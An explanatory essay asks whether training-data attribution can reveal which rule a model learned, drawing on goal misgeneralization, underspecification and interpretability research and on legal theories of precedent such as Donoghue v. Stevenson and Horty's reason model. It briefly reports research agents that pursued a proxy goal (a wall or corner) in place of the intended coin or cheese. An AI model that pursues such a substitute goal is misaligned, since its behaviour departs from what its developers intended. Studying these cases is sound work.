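# Can Example-Based Attribution Reveal Which General Rule a Model Learned?

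## What does it mean for a model to have learned one rule rather than another?

Training-data attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by estimating how much each training example affected it. A simpler, related method, the nearest-neighbor explanation, shows the training examples closest to the new input in the model's internal representation. Both give particular examples, but people who ask why a model did something usually want the general rule behind the output, because that rule will also apply to the next case. Several rules can fit the same training examples, so it is not obvious that a list of examples could show which one the model learned.

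### Fitting a model to examples

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the model adjusts its parameters on training data, often inputs paired with desired outputs, and researchers then test it on data it has not seen. A loss function expresses the gap between the model's answers and the desired ones as a single number, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if a given parameter increased slightly, for each parameter in the model. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.

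A model with only two parameters, ax + b, illustrates all of this. Suppose the training data consists of one example, with input 2 and desired output 6. Training starts at a = 1 and b = −1, so the model outputs 1, which is 5 too low, and the squared error gives a loss of 25. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 changes a to 2 and b to −0.5, which raises the output to 3.5 and lowers the loss to 6.25. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the parameters settle at a = 3 and b = 0, so the model has learned to multiply by three. Large neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, but they are trained by the same kind of procedure.

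Generalization means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Its opposite is memorization, where the model in effect stores a lookup table. Either can produce a perfect training score. Freeborn recounts experiments in which networks perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, although the same kind of network generalized well when the labels were real.

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns from rewards instead of desired outputs. It takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a video game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. Nobody marks the right move at each moment, and the agent's own play generates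 the data it learns from. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits both kinds of learning into one framework. In each, training selects a function from inputs to outputs because it scores well on the training data, whether the outputs are labels or moves.

### Candidate rules and separating cases

Suppose the only training example turns 2 into 6. Multiplying by three does this, and so does adding four. Both are candidate rules, meaning general rules that agree on every training example. To tell them apart, we need a separating case, an input on which they give different answers. For the input 5, the first rule gives 15 and the second gives 9.

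In the two-parameter model, the starting values alone determine which rule the model learns. Gradient descent leads to multiplying by three if it starts from a = 1 and b = −1, and to adding four if it starts from a = −1 and b = 3. If it starts from a = 0 and b = 0, it leads to 2.4x + 1.2, which also turns 2 into 6 but which nobody would have listed as a candidate.

Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of a model's parameters can both perform well in training and still differ at test. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the leanings toward some functions over others that its design and training procedure build in) and on random effects such as the initial parameters. Testing on held-out data does not help if the data come from the same source as the training examples, since the candidate rules will usually agree on those too. *Underspecification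 Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that models with equally strong held-out scores behaved very differently in deployment in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

Suppose that in every training level of the coin game, the coin lies at the far right, against a wall. An agent that learned "get the coin" and an agent that learned "go to the wall" will play those levels alike and collect the same reward. Putting the coin somewhere else tells them apart. Langosco and colleagues ran that test, and their agent mostly ignored the coin.

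Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a cleaner version of the same situation by training 270 small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to answer yes or no to strings of brackets. Half of the million training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were also properly nested. The other half had neither property, so a model could get every answer right by either counting brackets or checking nesting. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. All the models scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the ordinary kind, but on the strings that separate the rules, one group followed the counting rule and another followed the nesting rule. A small third group followed a rule the researchers had not built into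 the task, answering yes whenever the first bracket was an opening one. Network depth, a training setting that penalizes large weights, and the random seed all affected which rule a model followed.

### Three senses of "the rule it learned"

In the behavioral sense, the learned rule is whichever one matches the model's answers on cases where the candidate rules predict different answers. This sense is the easiest to check and probably the most important for anyone deploying the system, but the result depends on which cases are tried. An agent that runs past the coin has not learned "get the coin", but "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" both still fit its behavior. Telling those two apart requires a level with a wall the agent can pass through. The behavioral sense is also very easy to satisfy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019)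 distinguishes the objective a system appears to pursue from the one it actually uses internally, and points out that even a bottle cap appears to pursue the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

In the internal sense, which rule a model learned depends on which feature inside it drives its answers. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. At one layer of the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The agent's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, against 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels carry the cheese's location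 into the agent's choices, but only partly, since moving the cheese itself steered the agent more strongly than editing the channels did.

Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched a small network trained to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. They found 85 different sub-networks, or circuits, that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another. The evidence for such conflicts is weaker in language models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and concluded that circuits with different structures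 performed the same computation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined 28 questions where altering a group of 12 neurons flipped a small model's preferred answer. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone. These results are a reason to doubt any claim to have found the only circuit for a behavior, but they give weaker support to the idea that there is no fact about what the model computes.

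In the descriptive sense, the learned rule is the shortest description of what the model does. The idea has an exact form, which Freeborn sets out under the name of minimum description length. Let L(H) be the number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the number needed to write down the data D once H is known. The best hypothesis minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H),

and it has found real structure only if the total is smaller than L(D), the cost of listing the data outright. With the model's own inputs and answers as D, the winning H is a natural candidate for its rule. But the result depends on which inputs go into D. If they are all training levels, "go to the wall" compresses the agent's behavior about as well as "get the coin". Freeborn makes the related point that shortcuts, features that happen to predict the right answer in training, compress the data as well. Nor can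 one assume that training favors the simplest rule and read the answer off from there. In the bracket experiment, penalizing large weights pushed two-layer models toward nesting, and one- and three-layer models toward counting.

A single model can have learned different rules under these different senses, as the first-symbol group shows. On the separating strings, those models answer by the first bracket. On ordinary strings they must be doing something else, because the first bracket alone gets half of the no-cases wrong. The rule "answer yes if the counts match and the string begins with an opening bracket" describes their behavior on both kinds of string. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the network instead contains a circuit left over from early in training, which it suppresses on familiar strings but fails to suppress on unfamiliar ones.

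In the same experiment, some attention heads, components that control which parts of the input the network draws on, tracked nesting violations in ordinary strings. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the separating cases, but the heads did not always help them do so. When the researchers flattened attention in models with the more common type of head, those models followed the rule more closely. The same change made models with the rarer type follow it less closely, although the rarer type predicted the rule no better. A feature can therefore be a good sign that a model follows a rule while making the model follow it less closely.

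A model may also have learned a mixture of rules that apply under different conditions, rather than a single rule. The maze agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Across about 5,000 mazes, three simple distances correctly predicted its destination in 82.4% of cases, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. In the coin agent, the part that chose moves and the part that estimated their value had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

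### What attribution offers, and what "reveal" could mean

Attribution starts from a query, the input and output that the investigator wants to explain. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, describes the goal as determining each training item's causal effect on the behavior of interest. An item's similarity to the query in wording or meaning typically does not predict that effect, which is one reason to distinguish attribution from nearest-neighbor explanations. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call an example's influence positive if the example improves the model's performance on the query and negative if it worsens that performance. They add that the influence score can depend heavily on the model's design, the rest of the training set and the random seed. The true effect is never directly observed, so it is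 hard to tell whether an attribution is faithful, as *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) stresses.

Even a perfectly faithful score may not reveal which rule a model learned. The two-parameter model shows this with input 5 as the query. Without the single training example, the model that learned to multiply would have kept its starting values and answered 4 instead of 15, and the model that learned to add would have answered −2 instead of 9. The example's effect is 11 in both, so someone who saw only the example and its exact score could not tell the two models apart. One training example is an extreme case, and attribution may reveal more with richer data.

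Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, argue that existing attribution methods cannot explain how training data shapes the decisions a model learns. They instead extract an explicit policy from the model's internal features, then measure how each training example shifts it. They therefore use interpretability to identify the rule and attribution to trace it back to the training data.

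Whether attribution can "reveal" a rule depends on which candidate rules the investigator already has. The least demanding standard is confirmation. The investigator suspects that the coin agent learned "go to the wall" and checks whether the attributed examples support this suspicion. They do only if they would have looked different had the suspicion been false, so levels with a coin beside a wall don't support it. Choice is harder, because the examples must favor one rule over the others on a written list, and the list must contain the right one. Discovery is the hardest, because the investigator must use the examples to find a rule that nobody had listed. Li and colleagues discovered the first-symbol rule, but they did so by noticing that a group of models gave nearly identical answers on separating cases, not from any training example.

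### The comparison with judges

Lawyers have long worked on a similar problem, because later courts need to draw a general rule from the facts and outcome of a decided case. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that lawyers construct the binding part of a decision, the ratio decidendi, from the judgment, since judges very rarely identify it there. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares the role of precedent in law to that of training data in AI, and notes that past cases may support several possible rules equally well. Legal theory therefore offers developed views on when a set of cases determines a rule and when it leaves more than one rule possible.

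The comparison is weaker in two ways. First, judges usually give reasons, so a lawyer has the court's own account of why the facts led to the outcome, whereas a labeled training example contains only an input and a desired output. Second, precedents have authority. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a lower court must follow or distinguish a higher court's ruling even if it thinks the ruling was wrong. A training example only has a causal effect on the parameters, combined with the effects of every other example, and it may strengthen a rule that no one reading it would have drawn from it. But someone investigating a model can often build a separating case easily and test the model on it at once, while a lawyer must wait for someone to litigate the right dispute.

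## How do lawyers work out the rule in a decided case?

Only the ratio decidendi (Latin for "reason for deciding") of a judgment binds lower courts. Lawyers call the judge's other remarks about the law obiter dicta ("things said in passing"), and later courts need not follow them. The basic test for telling the two apart goes back to at least 1673, when an English chief justice, quoted in *Ratio Decidendi* (Lücke, 1989), held that an opinion is a mere dictum if the court could have given the same judgment without it, or while holding the opposite opinion.

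*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four reasons not to simply find the rule the judge states and apply it like a statute. The judge may state no rule, one that is too wide, or one that is too narrow, and the judges of an appeal court may state rules that are unrelated to one another. Lücke gives an example of a rule that turned out too narrow. In an 1867 case about a bank employee who had committed fraud for the bank's benefit, the judge included the words "for his master's benefit" in the rule that made employers liable. In 1912 the House of Lords, then the highest court of appeal, dropped those words and held an employer liable for a fraud that an employee had committed for personal gain.

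### The snail in the ginger beer

The standard example for testing methods of finding the ratio is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish dispute about a bottle of ginger beer. According to the Scottish Law Reports, Mary Donoghue went to a café in Paisley in August 1928 with a friend, who bought her the ginger beer. The bottle had a metal cap and was made of dark, opaque glass. Donoghue had already drunk some when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated out. Donoghue said she became ill, and she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500.

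Donoghue could not sue for breach of contract, because her friend had bought the drink. Stevenson argued that a manufacturer owed no duty of care to a consumer with whom it had no contract, unless the product was dangerous in itself or the manufacturer knew of a danger. The Scottish appeal court agreed, following its own 1929 decision about a mouse in ginger beer. ICLR's *Annual Lecture Transcript 2010* (2010) notes that the same four judges heard both appeals. In May 1932 the House of Lords reversed the decision by three to two. It ruled only that Donoghue would have a claim if her account was true. No court established whether there was a snail, because one of the parties died before the case went to trial.

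The published report contains several possible rules, and Donoghue has a claim under all of them. Lord Atkin, one of the majority, began by asking whether the maker of "an article of drink" owes a duty to the consumer when nobody can inspect the drink first. The summary at the head of the report widens this to products "intended for human consumption". Atkin's closing statement, which LawGovPol's *Case study* quotes as the ratio, covers products generally, if the manufacturer sells them to reach the consumer as they left the factory. Atkin also stated a much broader principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone an act affects so closely and directly that the person acting should have them in mind.

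These rules would lead to different results in three other disputes. Atkin mentioned poisoned chocolates and harmful soap. Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, raised the case of a negligently built house whose ceiling falls on the occupier. In the table, "silent" means that the rule neither gives the injured person a claim nor rules one out.

| Who owes a duty of care | Chocolates | Soap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
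| Makers of drinks that nobody can inspect before use | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Makers of products for human consumption that nobody can inspect before use | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Makers of any product sold to reach the consumer unchanged | Yes | Yes | Silent |
| Anyone whose carelessness is likely to injure a "neighbour" | Yes | Yes | Arguably yes |

### Reversing the supposed rule

In *The Study of Cases* (1892), a manual for American law students, Wambaugh turned the old idea about dicta into a procedure now known as the inversion test. The student writes down the supposed rule, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed version. If it could, the case is not a precedent for the original rule; otherwise it is, and possibly for other rules too.

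Under the test, Atkin's remark about soap is a dictum. The reverse of the remark is "makers of soap owe the user no duty of care", and the House of Lords could have believed this and still decided in Donoghue's favor. The rule "makers of sealed drinks owe the consumer a duty of care" passes the test, because Donoghue would have lost if the court had believed the opposite.

The wider rules also pass the test. If no manufacturer of any product owes a duty to consumers, Donoghue loses again. A weaker reversal of the wide rule is "not every manufacturer owes a duty". The court could have believed that and still held makers of drinks liable, so the wide rule now fails. But the rule about drinks fails in the same way, because the court could have thought that makers of ginger beer owe a duty and makers of lemonade do not. Repeating this step narrows the rule until it covers little more than Stevenson's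 own bottles. The test can therefore remove remarks that played no part in the decision, but it cannot determine how wide the rule is.

Wambaugh's test also fails when a decision rests on two independent grounds, as in the mouse case, *Mullen v. Barr*. The judges gave two reasons for ruling for the manufacturer. Nobody had proved negligence, and two of the judges thought that the manufacturer would not have been liable to the consumers even if it had been negligent. If the court had instead believed that a negligent manufacturer is liable to consumers, the manufacturer would still have won for lack of proof. By Wambaugh's test, then, the case is not a precedent on whether manufacturers owe consumers a duty.

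One of the four Scottish judges in Donoghue's case, Lord Hunter, made essentially this argument and said it left him free to decide for her. The other three maintained that there was no duty. Even Donoghue's own lawyers told the House of Lords that the Scottish court had been logically bound to follow the mouse case, which they asked the House to overturn. The difficulty is worse when both grounds for a decision are rules of law. If either rule is reversed, the other still supports the decision, so by the test the case is a precedent for neither, although English courts ordinarily treat both as binding.

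To use the test, a lawyer needs a stated candidate rule and needs to know what the court would have decided if it had believed the opposite. The opinion usually provides evidence for both, but a list of attributed training examples provides none for either. The closest thing to inversion in attribution is the leave-one-out effect, which measures what changes when an example is removed rather than when a rule is reversed.

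### Joining the outcome to the material facts

Arthur Goodhart, an American who taught law in England, proposed a different procedure in "Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case" (1930). He argued that the rule of a case is not necessarily the one the judge states. Instead, the lawyer should identify the facts that the judge treated as material and join them to the decision the judge based on them. Fordham (1931), in *Essays in Jurisprudence and the Common Law*, a review of the book in which Goodhart reprinted the essay, points out that the hard part is finding out which facts the judge considered material. Goodhart gave guidelines for this, including:

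- Take the facts as the judge states them, even if the court's records suggest something else.
- Treat facts about person, time, place, kind and amount as immaterial unless the judge says that they matter.
- Otherwise accept the judge's own view, express or implied, of which facts are material. If the judge leaves out a fact that appears in the record, presume that it is immaterial.
- If the opinion does not sort the facts, treat all the facts it states as material, except those that are plainly not.
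- If several judges agree on the outcome but rely on different facts, include all the facts that any of them treated as material.

It does not matter to the rule who Donoghue was, that she was in Paisley, that the year was 1928 or that the animal was a snail. Buckmaster himself said that her case differed from the earlier one only in involving a snail instead of a mouse. The remaining facts are that a manufacturer carelessly prepared a product, packaged it so that nobody could inspect it, and sold it through a retailer to a consumer, whom it injured. These facts and the outcome together give a rule that such a manufacturer is liable.

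Atkin's remarks leave it unclear whether it is material that the product was a drink. His opening question mentions only drink, which suggests that it is material, but he later says that the same liability must exist for medicine, ointment and soap. Under the guidelines, a lawyer should follow the judge's view of the facts, but they do not settle which of these passages expresses that view.

Lücke explains that "material" is also ambiguous, because a fact may help to justify a particular decision without being a condition of the rule that should govern later cases. In the bank fraud, the employee's intention to benefit the bank was a strong reason for making the bank pay, but the House of Lords later held that employers could be liable without such an intention. The opaque bottle may be material to Donoghue's case in the same limited way. It strengthened her claim, but someone who drank from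 a clear bottle might also have had one.

When a court gives no opinion, Fordham reports, Goodhart would treat every fact in the record as material unless it is immaterial on its face. The resulting rule is usually much narrower than the one the court would have adopted, so Fordham regards it as tentative. A later court may find that some of the facts did not matter. Lawyers still try to learn from such cases. Lücke mentions *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), where the whole judgment was one sentence announcing that the defendants had won. Lawyers have debated the case ever since.

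A labeled training example is much like a case without an opinion. Under Goodhart's guideline, the coin, the wall and the position at the far right would all be material facts in the coin game's training levels. The rule would be to go to a coin that lies against a wall at the far right, and it would not cover levels where the coin is somewhere else. Courts can accept such a narrow rule because another court will decide the next dispute. A trained agent, however, acts in some way in every level it is given, including levels the rule does not cover.

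Goodhart's procedure therefore depends on someone selecting the facts that matter. In law, the judge does this and records the selection in the opinion. An attribution list selects only whole examples, so it can show that a particular level of the coin game mattered a great deal, but not whether the coin or the wall was the reason.

### One fact, many descriptions

Between 1957 and 1959, J. L. Montrose, A. W. B. Simpson and Goodhart himself argued about Goodhart's theory in the *Modern Law Review*. Montrose used "ratio decidendi" for the principle that the judge put forward as the basis of the decision, and treated whether that principle binds anyone as a separate question. Simpson also started from the rule that the judge laid down, expressly or by implication, and he described a legal rule as a set of facts with a legal result attached. Goodhart defended his original theory.

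Montrose objected mainly that Simpson and Goodhart had both blurred the difference between particular facts and classes of facts. The court heard about one snail in one bottle, but a rule has to cover a class of things. Montrose suggested that the snail could be generalized to a harmful drink, a harmful thing for human consumption, a harmful thing for personal use, or a thing capable of any kind of harm. Simpson rejected the distinction with arguments that Lücke finds inconclusive, and Goodhart's reply did not address it.

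Julius Stone, an Australian legal theorist, made much more of this point in "The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi" (1959), and Samek quotes his argument in *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi* (1964). Suppose a case report contains nine facts. In principle, there could be a different rule for every combination of them, and each fact can be described at several levels of generality. If a rule can include or leave out each fact, there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations. If it can also describe each included fact at any of four levels, there are 5⁹ − 1, or nearly two million. All of these rules fit the case, though no lawyer would propose most of them.

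The descriptions also can't always be ranked from narrow to wide. Samek observes that "any dead snails" may be narrower or wider than "any noxious matter", depending on the purpose of the classification. Someone enforcing an embargo on snails would count harmless snails but not noxious matter without snails in it.

Stone concluded that a precedent strictly binds a later court only if the facts of the two cases are identical, which practically never happens. Otherwise, the later court must decide which similarities are relevant, and it cannot read the answer off the earlier decision. This is a serious objection to Goodhart's theory, because even a complete and undisputed list of the material facts would not determine the rule.

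### Narrowing the choice

Lawyers nevertheless agree about many precedents, so something must reduce the number of possible rules. One answer, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality over the others. Atkin argued that a manufacturer knows the consumer will open the package, that nobody can usefully inspect the contents before then, and that without a duty of care the injured consumer might have no remedy against anyone. These reasons apply to soap as much as to ginger beer, so a rule limited to drinks looks too narrow. They apply less clearly to a ceiling, since a buyer can often have a house inspected.

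Atkin also warned judges against stating the law more widely than necessary, because they might leave out something essential. This warning counts against treating his "neighbour" principle as the whole rule, but his reasoning does not exclude that reading. According to the encyclopedia, some judgments leave the right level of generality unclear.

Lücke has another reply to Stone. He argues that a stated rule binds later courts only in cases at least as strong as the original. His example is a claim by the husband of a woman who died of shock after seeing a car endanger her child. If a stranger had died of shock instead, the claim would be weaker, and the precedent would not strictly cover it. But a precedent about a stranger would apply with even greater force to a mother. Similarly, Donoghue's case would clearly govern a claim against a manufacturer who had watched the snail crawl into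 the bottle. This reply avoids choosing a level of generality, but it requires judging which cases are stronger. That judgment depends on why manufacturers should pay at all, which the facts and the outcome do not reveal.

Other decided cases also help. In *George v. Skivington* (1869), a man bought a hairwash for his wife from the chemist who had made it. The hairwash injured her, and the court allowed her claim. The House of Lords approved that decision in Donoghue's case, so a single rule that explains both results cannot be limited to drinks. A case that the injured person lost might limit how broad the rule can be. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the driver of a mail coach was hurt when it broke down, and he lost his claim against the man who had contracted to keep it in repair.

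Atkin and Buckmaster disagreed about what that case had decided. Buckmaster thought it showed that the manufacturer of any article owes no duty to third parties, so Donoghue should lose. Atkin thought it showed only that the repair contract gave the driver no rights, because the driver had alleged no negligence apart from the breach of that contract. Earlier cases can therefore narrow the choice of rule, but lawyers must first work out the rule in each of them, which raises the same difficulties.

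Later cases narrowed the choice further. In 1935 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from much of the British Empire, applied Donoghue's case to woolen underwear containing a chemical that had given the wearer a skin disease. After that, it was very hard to argue that the rule covered only food and drink. Buckmaster's question about houses was harder to settle. In *Dutton v. Bognor Regis* (1972), the English Court of Appeal held a local council liable for passing the defective foundations of a house. The House of Lords later disapproved the decision, but it remains influential in Canada and New Zealand, so courts that started from the same 1932 precedent ended up with different rules.

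Samek reports that Rupert Cross, a leading writer on precedent, defined the ratio as a rule the judge treated as a necessary step in reaching the conclusion, but finally admitted that it may vary with later interpretations. A court that decides a separating case may therefore be partly making the rule. Testing a trained model on such a case, however, does not change its parameters, so its answer is evidence about a rule it already followed.

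An attribution list supplies the other cases, but nothing else that lawyers use to narrow the choice. It includes neither the reasons for preferring one level of generality to another nor an account of what makes one case stronger than the next. The other cases may still rule out a guess that the training data contradict, just as the hairwash rules out a duty limited to drinks. But the hairwash helps because it is not a drink. In the coin game, every training level had the coin against the wall, so even a list of a hundred influential levels would not distinguish a rule about reaching the coin from a rule about reaching the wall.

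## Do decided cases contain a rule at all?

Wambaugh and Goodhart disagreed about how to find the rule in a case, but both assumed that a case contains one. Some legal philosophers reject that assumption and think a precedent instead gives later courts a principle, a judgment about which reasons outweigh others, or only a result. The same doubt applies to a trained model, because asking which rule it learned assumes that it learned one.

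The main test of these accounts is distinguishing, where a later court declines to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a relevant way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee, who holds property on another person's behalf, wrongly gives it away, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The earlier ruling covers this recipient too, yet the later court may let her keep the property because she relied on the gift.

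When a court distinguishes a precedent, its ruling must retain the factors in the earlier ratio and still support the result that the earlier court reached. The ruling about the loan meets both formal constraints, because it retains the breach of trust and the lack of payment, adds the reliance, and leaves the first recipient obliged to return the property. Even a lower court that cannot overrule the precedent may distinguish it in this way.

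### Rules and principles

Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer have defended versions of the view that a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. Lamond (2005), in *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, argues that this view cannot easily explain distinguishing. People usually want rules because they settle whole classes of cases in advance, so it would be strange to let every lower court narrow a rule that it has no power to reject.

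Raz suggested in reply that a court may narrow the rule only as the earlier court would have done. Schauer replies that there is a presumption against distinguishing. In the encyclopedia entry, Lamond answers that courts often observe neither restriction. McBride (2018) objects in *No Reasons* that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account. On Alexander's stricter view, a rule controls every later case it covers until a court with the authority to overrule it does so. This removes the puzzle, but only by rejecting much of what courts do when they distinguish cases. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) accept that their model's main drawback is its apparent resistance to change, and they propose refinements to make legal reform easier.

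Ronald Dworkin and Michael Moore instead argue that precedents bind through the principles that justify them. Courts then need no special power to distinguish a precedent, because the reasons for making someone return a gift, for example, may not apply to a person who has relied on it. But courts also distinguish precedents when the original justification still applies and something new outweighs it. Moore's version can allow for this because it is based on the principles that best fit and justify all the past results together, rather than on the earlier court's own justification.

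A harder objection is that a court has to follow or distinguish a precedent only if the ratio covers the new facts. Otherwise, the precedent is at most an analogy, which the court may decline to follow. If the underlying principles were binding, analogies would be binding too. Stephen Perry, another defender of principles, treats the ratio as convenient shorthand for their overall effect. This explains why judges take so little care over its wording, but not why they have no duty to follow or distinguish a precedent when its ratio doesn't cover the new facts.

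### Reasons and results

Lamond proposes that a precedent records a decision about the balance of reasons on one set of facts. Later courts must treat that decision as correct, but it does not settle what to do when the facts differ. On this account, distinguishing an earlier case is an ordinary part of following precedent, since new facts can bring new reasons.

The worry is that a court could escape a precedent it dislikes by citing any difference, such as that the first trust case was about jewelry and the new one is about land. Lamond replies that a difference counts only if it gives the court a better argument against the earlier result than the facts of the earlier case did. If land raises no special considerations, the court must follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

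The philosopher John Horty developed Lamond's idea into a formal theory called the reason model, which Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, restates. A factor is a legally relevant fact that favors one side, and a reason is a set of factors that favor the same side. Let W be the factors in a precedent that favored the winner, L those that favored the loser, and R the reason the court gave, which must come from W. The decision ranks a reason V for the winner's side above a reason U for the loser's side whenever

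R ⊆ V and U ⊆ L.

The court's reason, and any larger reason that includes it, outranks every reason the losing side had. A set of precedents is inconsistent if it ranks reason V above reason U and also U above V. A later court may decide for either side as long as adding its decision and reason to a consistent set of precedents keeps the set consistent.

Horty also defined a result model, which ignores R. If W′ and L′ are the factors for each side in the new case, the precedent binds only when

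W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.

The new case must contain everything that favored the earlier winner, and nothing favoring the other side that was absent from the precedent. Lawyers call this a fortiori ("with stronger reason") reasoning. Lücke similarly replied to Stone that a precedent governs only cases at least as strong. Horty connects the model with Goodhart, who also tied the outcome to the facts rather than to the court's wording.

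### A sealed bottle, a clear bottle and a warning

A simplified version of the ginger-beer case shows how the accounts differ. Two factors favor the drinker: the manufacturer sealed the drink (p1) and the bottle was opaque (p2). The manufacturer had no contract with the drinker (d1), which favors the manufacturer. The court rules for the drinker and gives the seal as its only reason, so R = {p1}.

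In new case A, the bottle is sealed but clear, and there is again no contract, so the factors are p1 and d1. New case B has all the factors of the precedent, but the drinker also ignored a warning on the label, which is a further factor in the manufacturer's favor (d2).

| What the precedent leaves | Case A: p1, d1 | Case B: p1, p2, d1, d2 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that the drinker wins if the drink was sealed | Drinker wins, unless the court narrows the rule | Drinker wins, unless the court narrows the rule |
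| A principle | Depends on why the seal mattered | Depends on why the seal mattered |
| A ranking of reasons | Drinker must win | Either side may win |
| A result | Either side may win | Either side may win |

On the rule account, a court that wants to find for the manufacturer in B can add "unless the drinker ignored a warning" to the rule. The narrower rule keeps p1, and the original drinker still wins under it, so it meets both constraints on distinguishing.

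In the reason model, the precedent ranks {p1} above {d1}. Only d1 favors the manufacturer in A, so a decision for the manufacturer would rank {d1} above {p1} and contradict the precedent. In B the court may find for the manufacturer if its reason includes the warning (d2), because the precedent didn't rank anything above d2. The court may not rely on the missing contract (d1) alone.

Under the result model, both courts are free to decide either way, because A lacks the opaque glass and B adds a factor favoring the manufacturer. On the principle account, the factors alone do not give an answer. If the seal mattered because it kept the drinker from inspecting the contents, the clear bottle in A weakens her claim, because she might have seen the snail.

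A court could also try to avoid following the precedent in A by saying that the earlier decision rested on both the seal and the opaque glass. This changes R from {p1} to {p1, p2}, so A no longer contains the whole reason. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and gives a real example from English law, where an old doctrine held that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier decisions as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

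Mullins proves that if courts may read extra facts into a precedent's ratio without limit, the reason model reduces to the result model, because the reasons courts state no longer constrain anyone. Horty replies that a court that does this is implicitly overruling the precedent, not distinguishing it. Mullins also treats the practice as a form of overruling and explores further limits on it that would keep the two models distinct in practice.

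One could also count the clear glass in A as a new factor for the manufacturer, which would make this ordinary distinguishing. But the absence of a factor for one side does not always help the other. Mullins notes that in a trade secrets dispute, evidence that the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant.

The opposite complaint about the result model is that it constrains courts too little. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that 26 factors allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible descriptions of a case, so a lawyer can easily find a factor that distinguishes a precedent. It proposes applying precedents to one issue at a time. An issue that depends on only two factors has four possible descriptions, so a precedent on that issue is much harder to distinguish.

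### The accounts as hypotheses about a model

If the ginger-beer case were a training example, with no stated reason, it would show that the seal and the opaque glass together outweighed the missing contract, but not whether the seal alone would have been enough. By itself, it would support only the result model's constraint, which leaves both A and B possible.

A trained model still has to answer A and B. It may apply a rule, such as "the drinker wins if the drink was sealed". It may weigh features against one another, which corresponds to ranking reasons. Or it may have little beyond stored cases and answer a new case by matching it to the most similar one. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes legal reasoning from precedent in terms of classifiers, which are functions that assign inputs to categories.

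If the model finds for the manufacturer in A, it is neither applying the rule about seals nor weighing the seal above the missing contract. If it finds for the drinker in A and the manufacturer in B, it isn't applying the rule, but it could still be weighing features. If it finds for the drinker in both, all three hypotheses remain possible, because the stored precedent might be the closest match each time.

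To tell whether the answers come from a rule or from weighing factors, an investigator can keep the seal and add factors that favor the manufacturer one at a time. The answer never changes under the rule, but it eventually changes if the factors are being weighed, unless the seal outweighs all the others combined. If it does, the two hypotheses predict the same answer in every case.

An investigator should be able to tell whether a model is matching stored cases by changing details that ought not to matter, such as the town or the kind of animal in the bottle. If it is, the effect of a change will depend on which training examples are similar to the altered case. A model that has learned a shortcut might also respond to these details, but it should respond in much the same way across cases.

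Another test is to strengthen the winning side of a training case, for example by adding that the manufacturer had known about the snails. If the model now switches to deciding for the manufacturer, it violates even the result model. A rule that only adds up feature weights could not produce that switch, but a rule in which features interact could. The boundary between weighing features and consulting stored cases is not sharp, since some models' predictions can be written as a weighted sum over either features or training examples.

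### Treating training data as precedents

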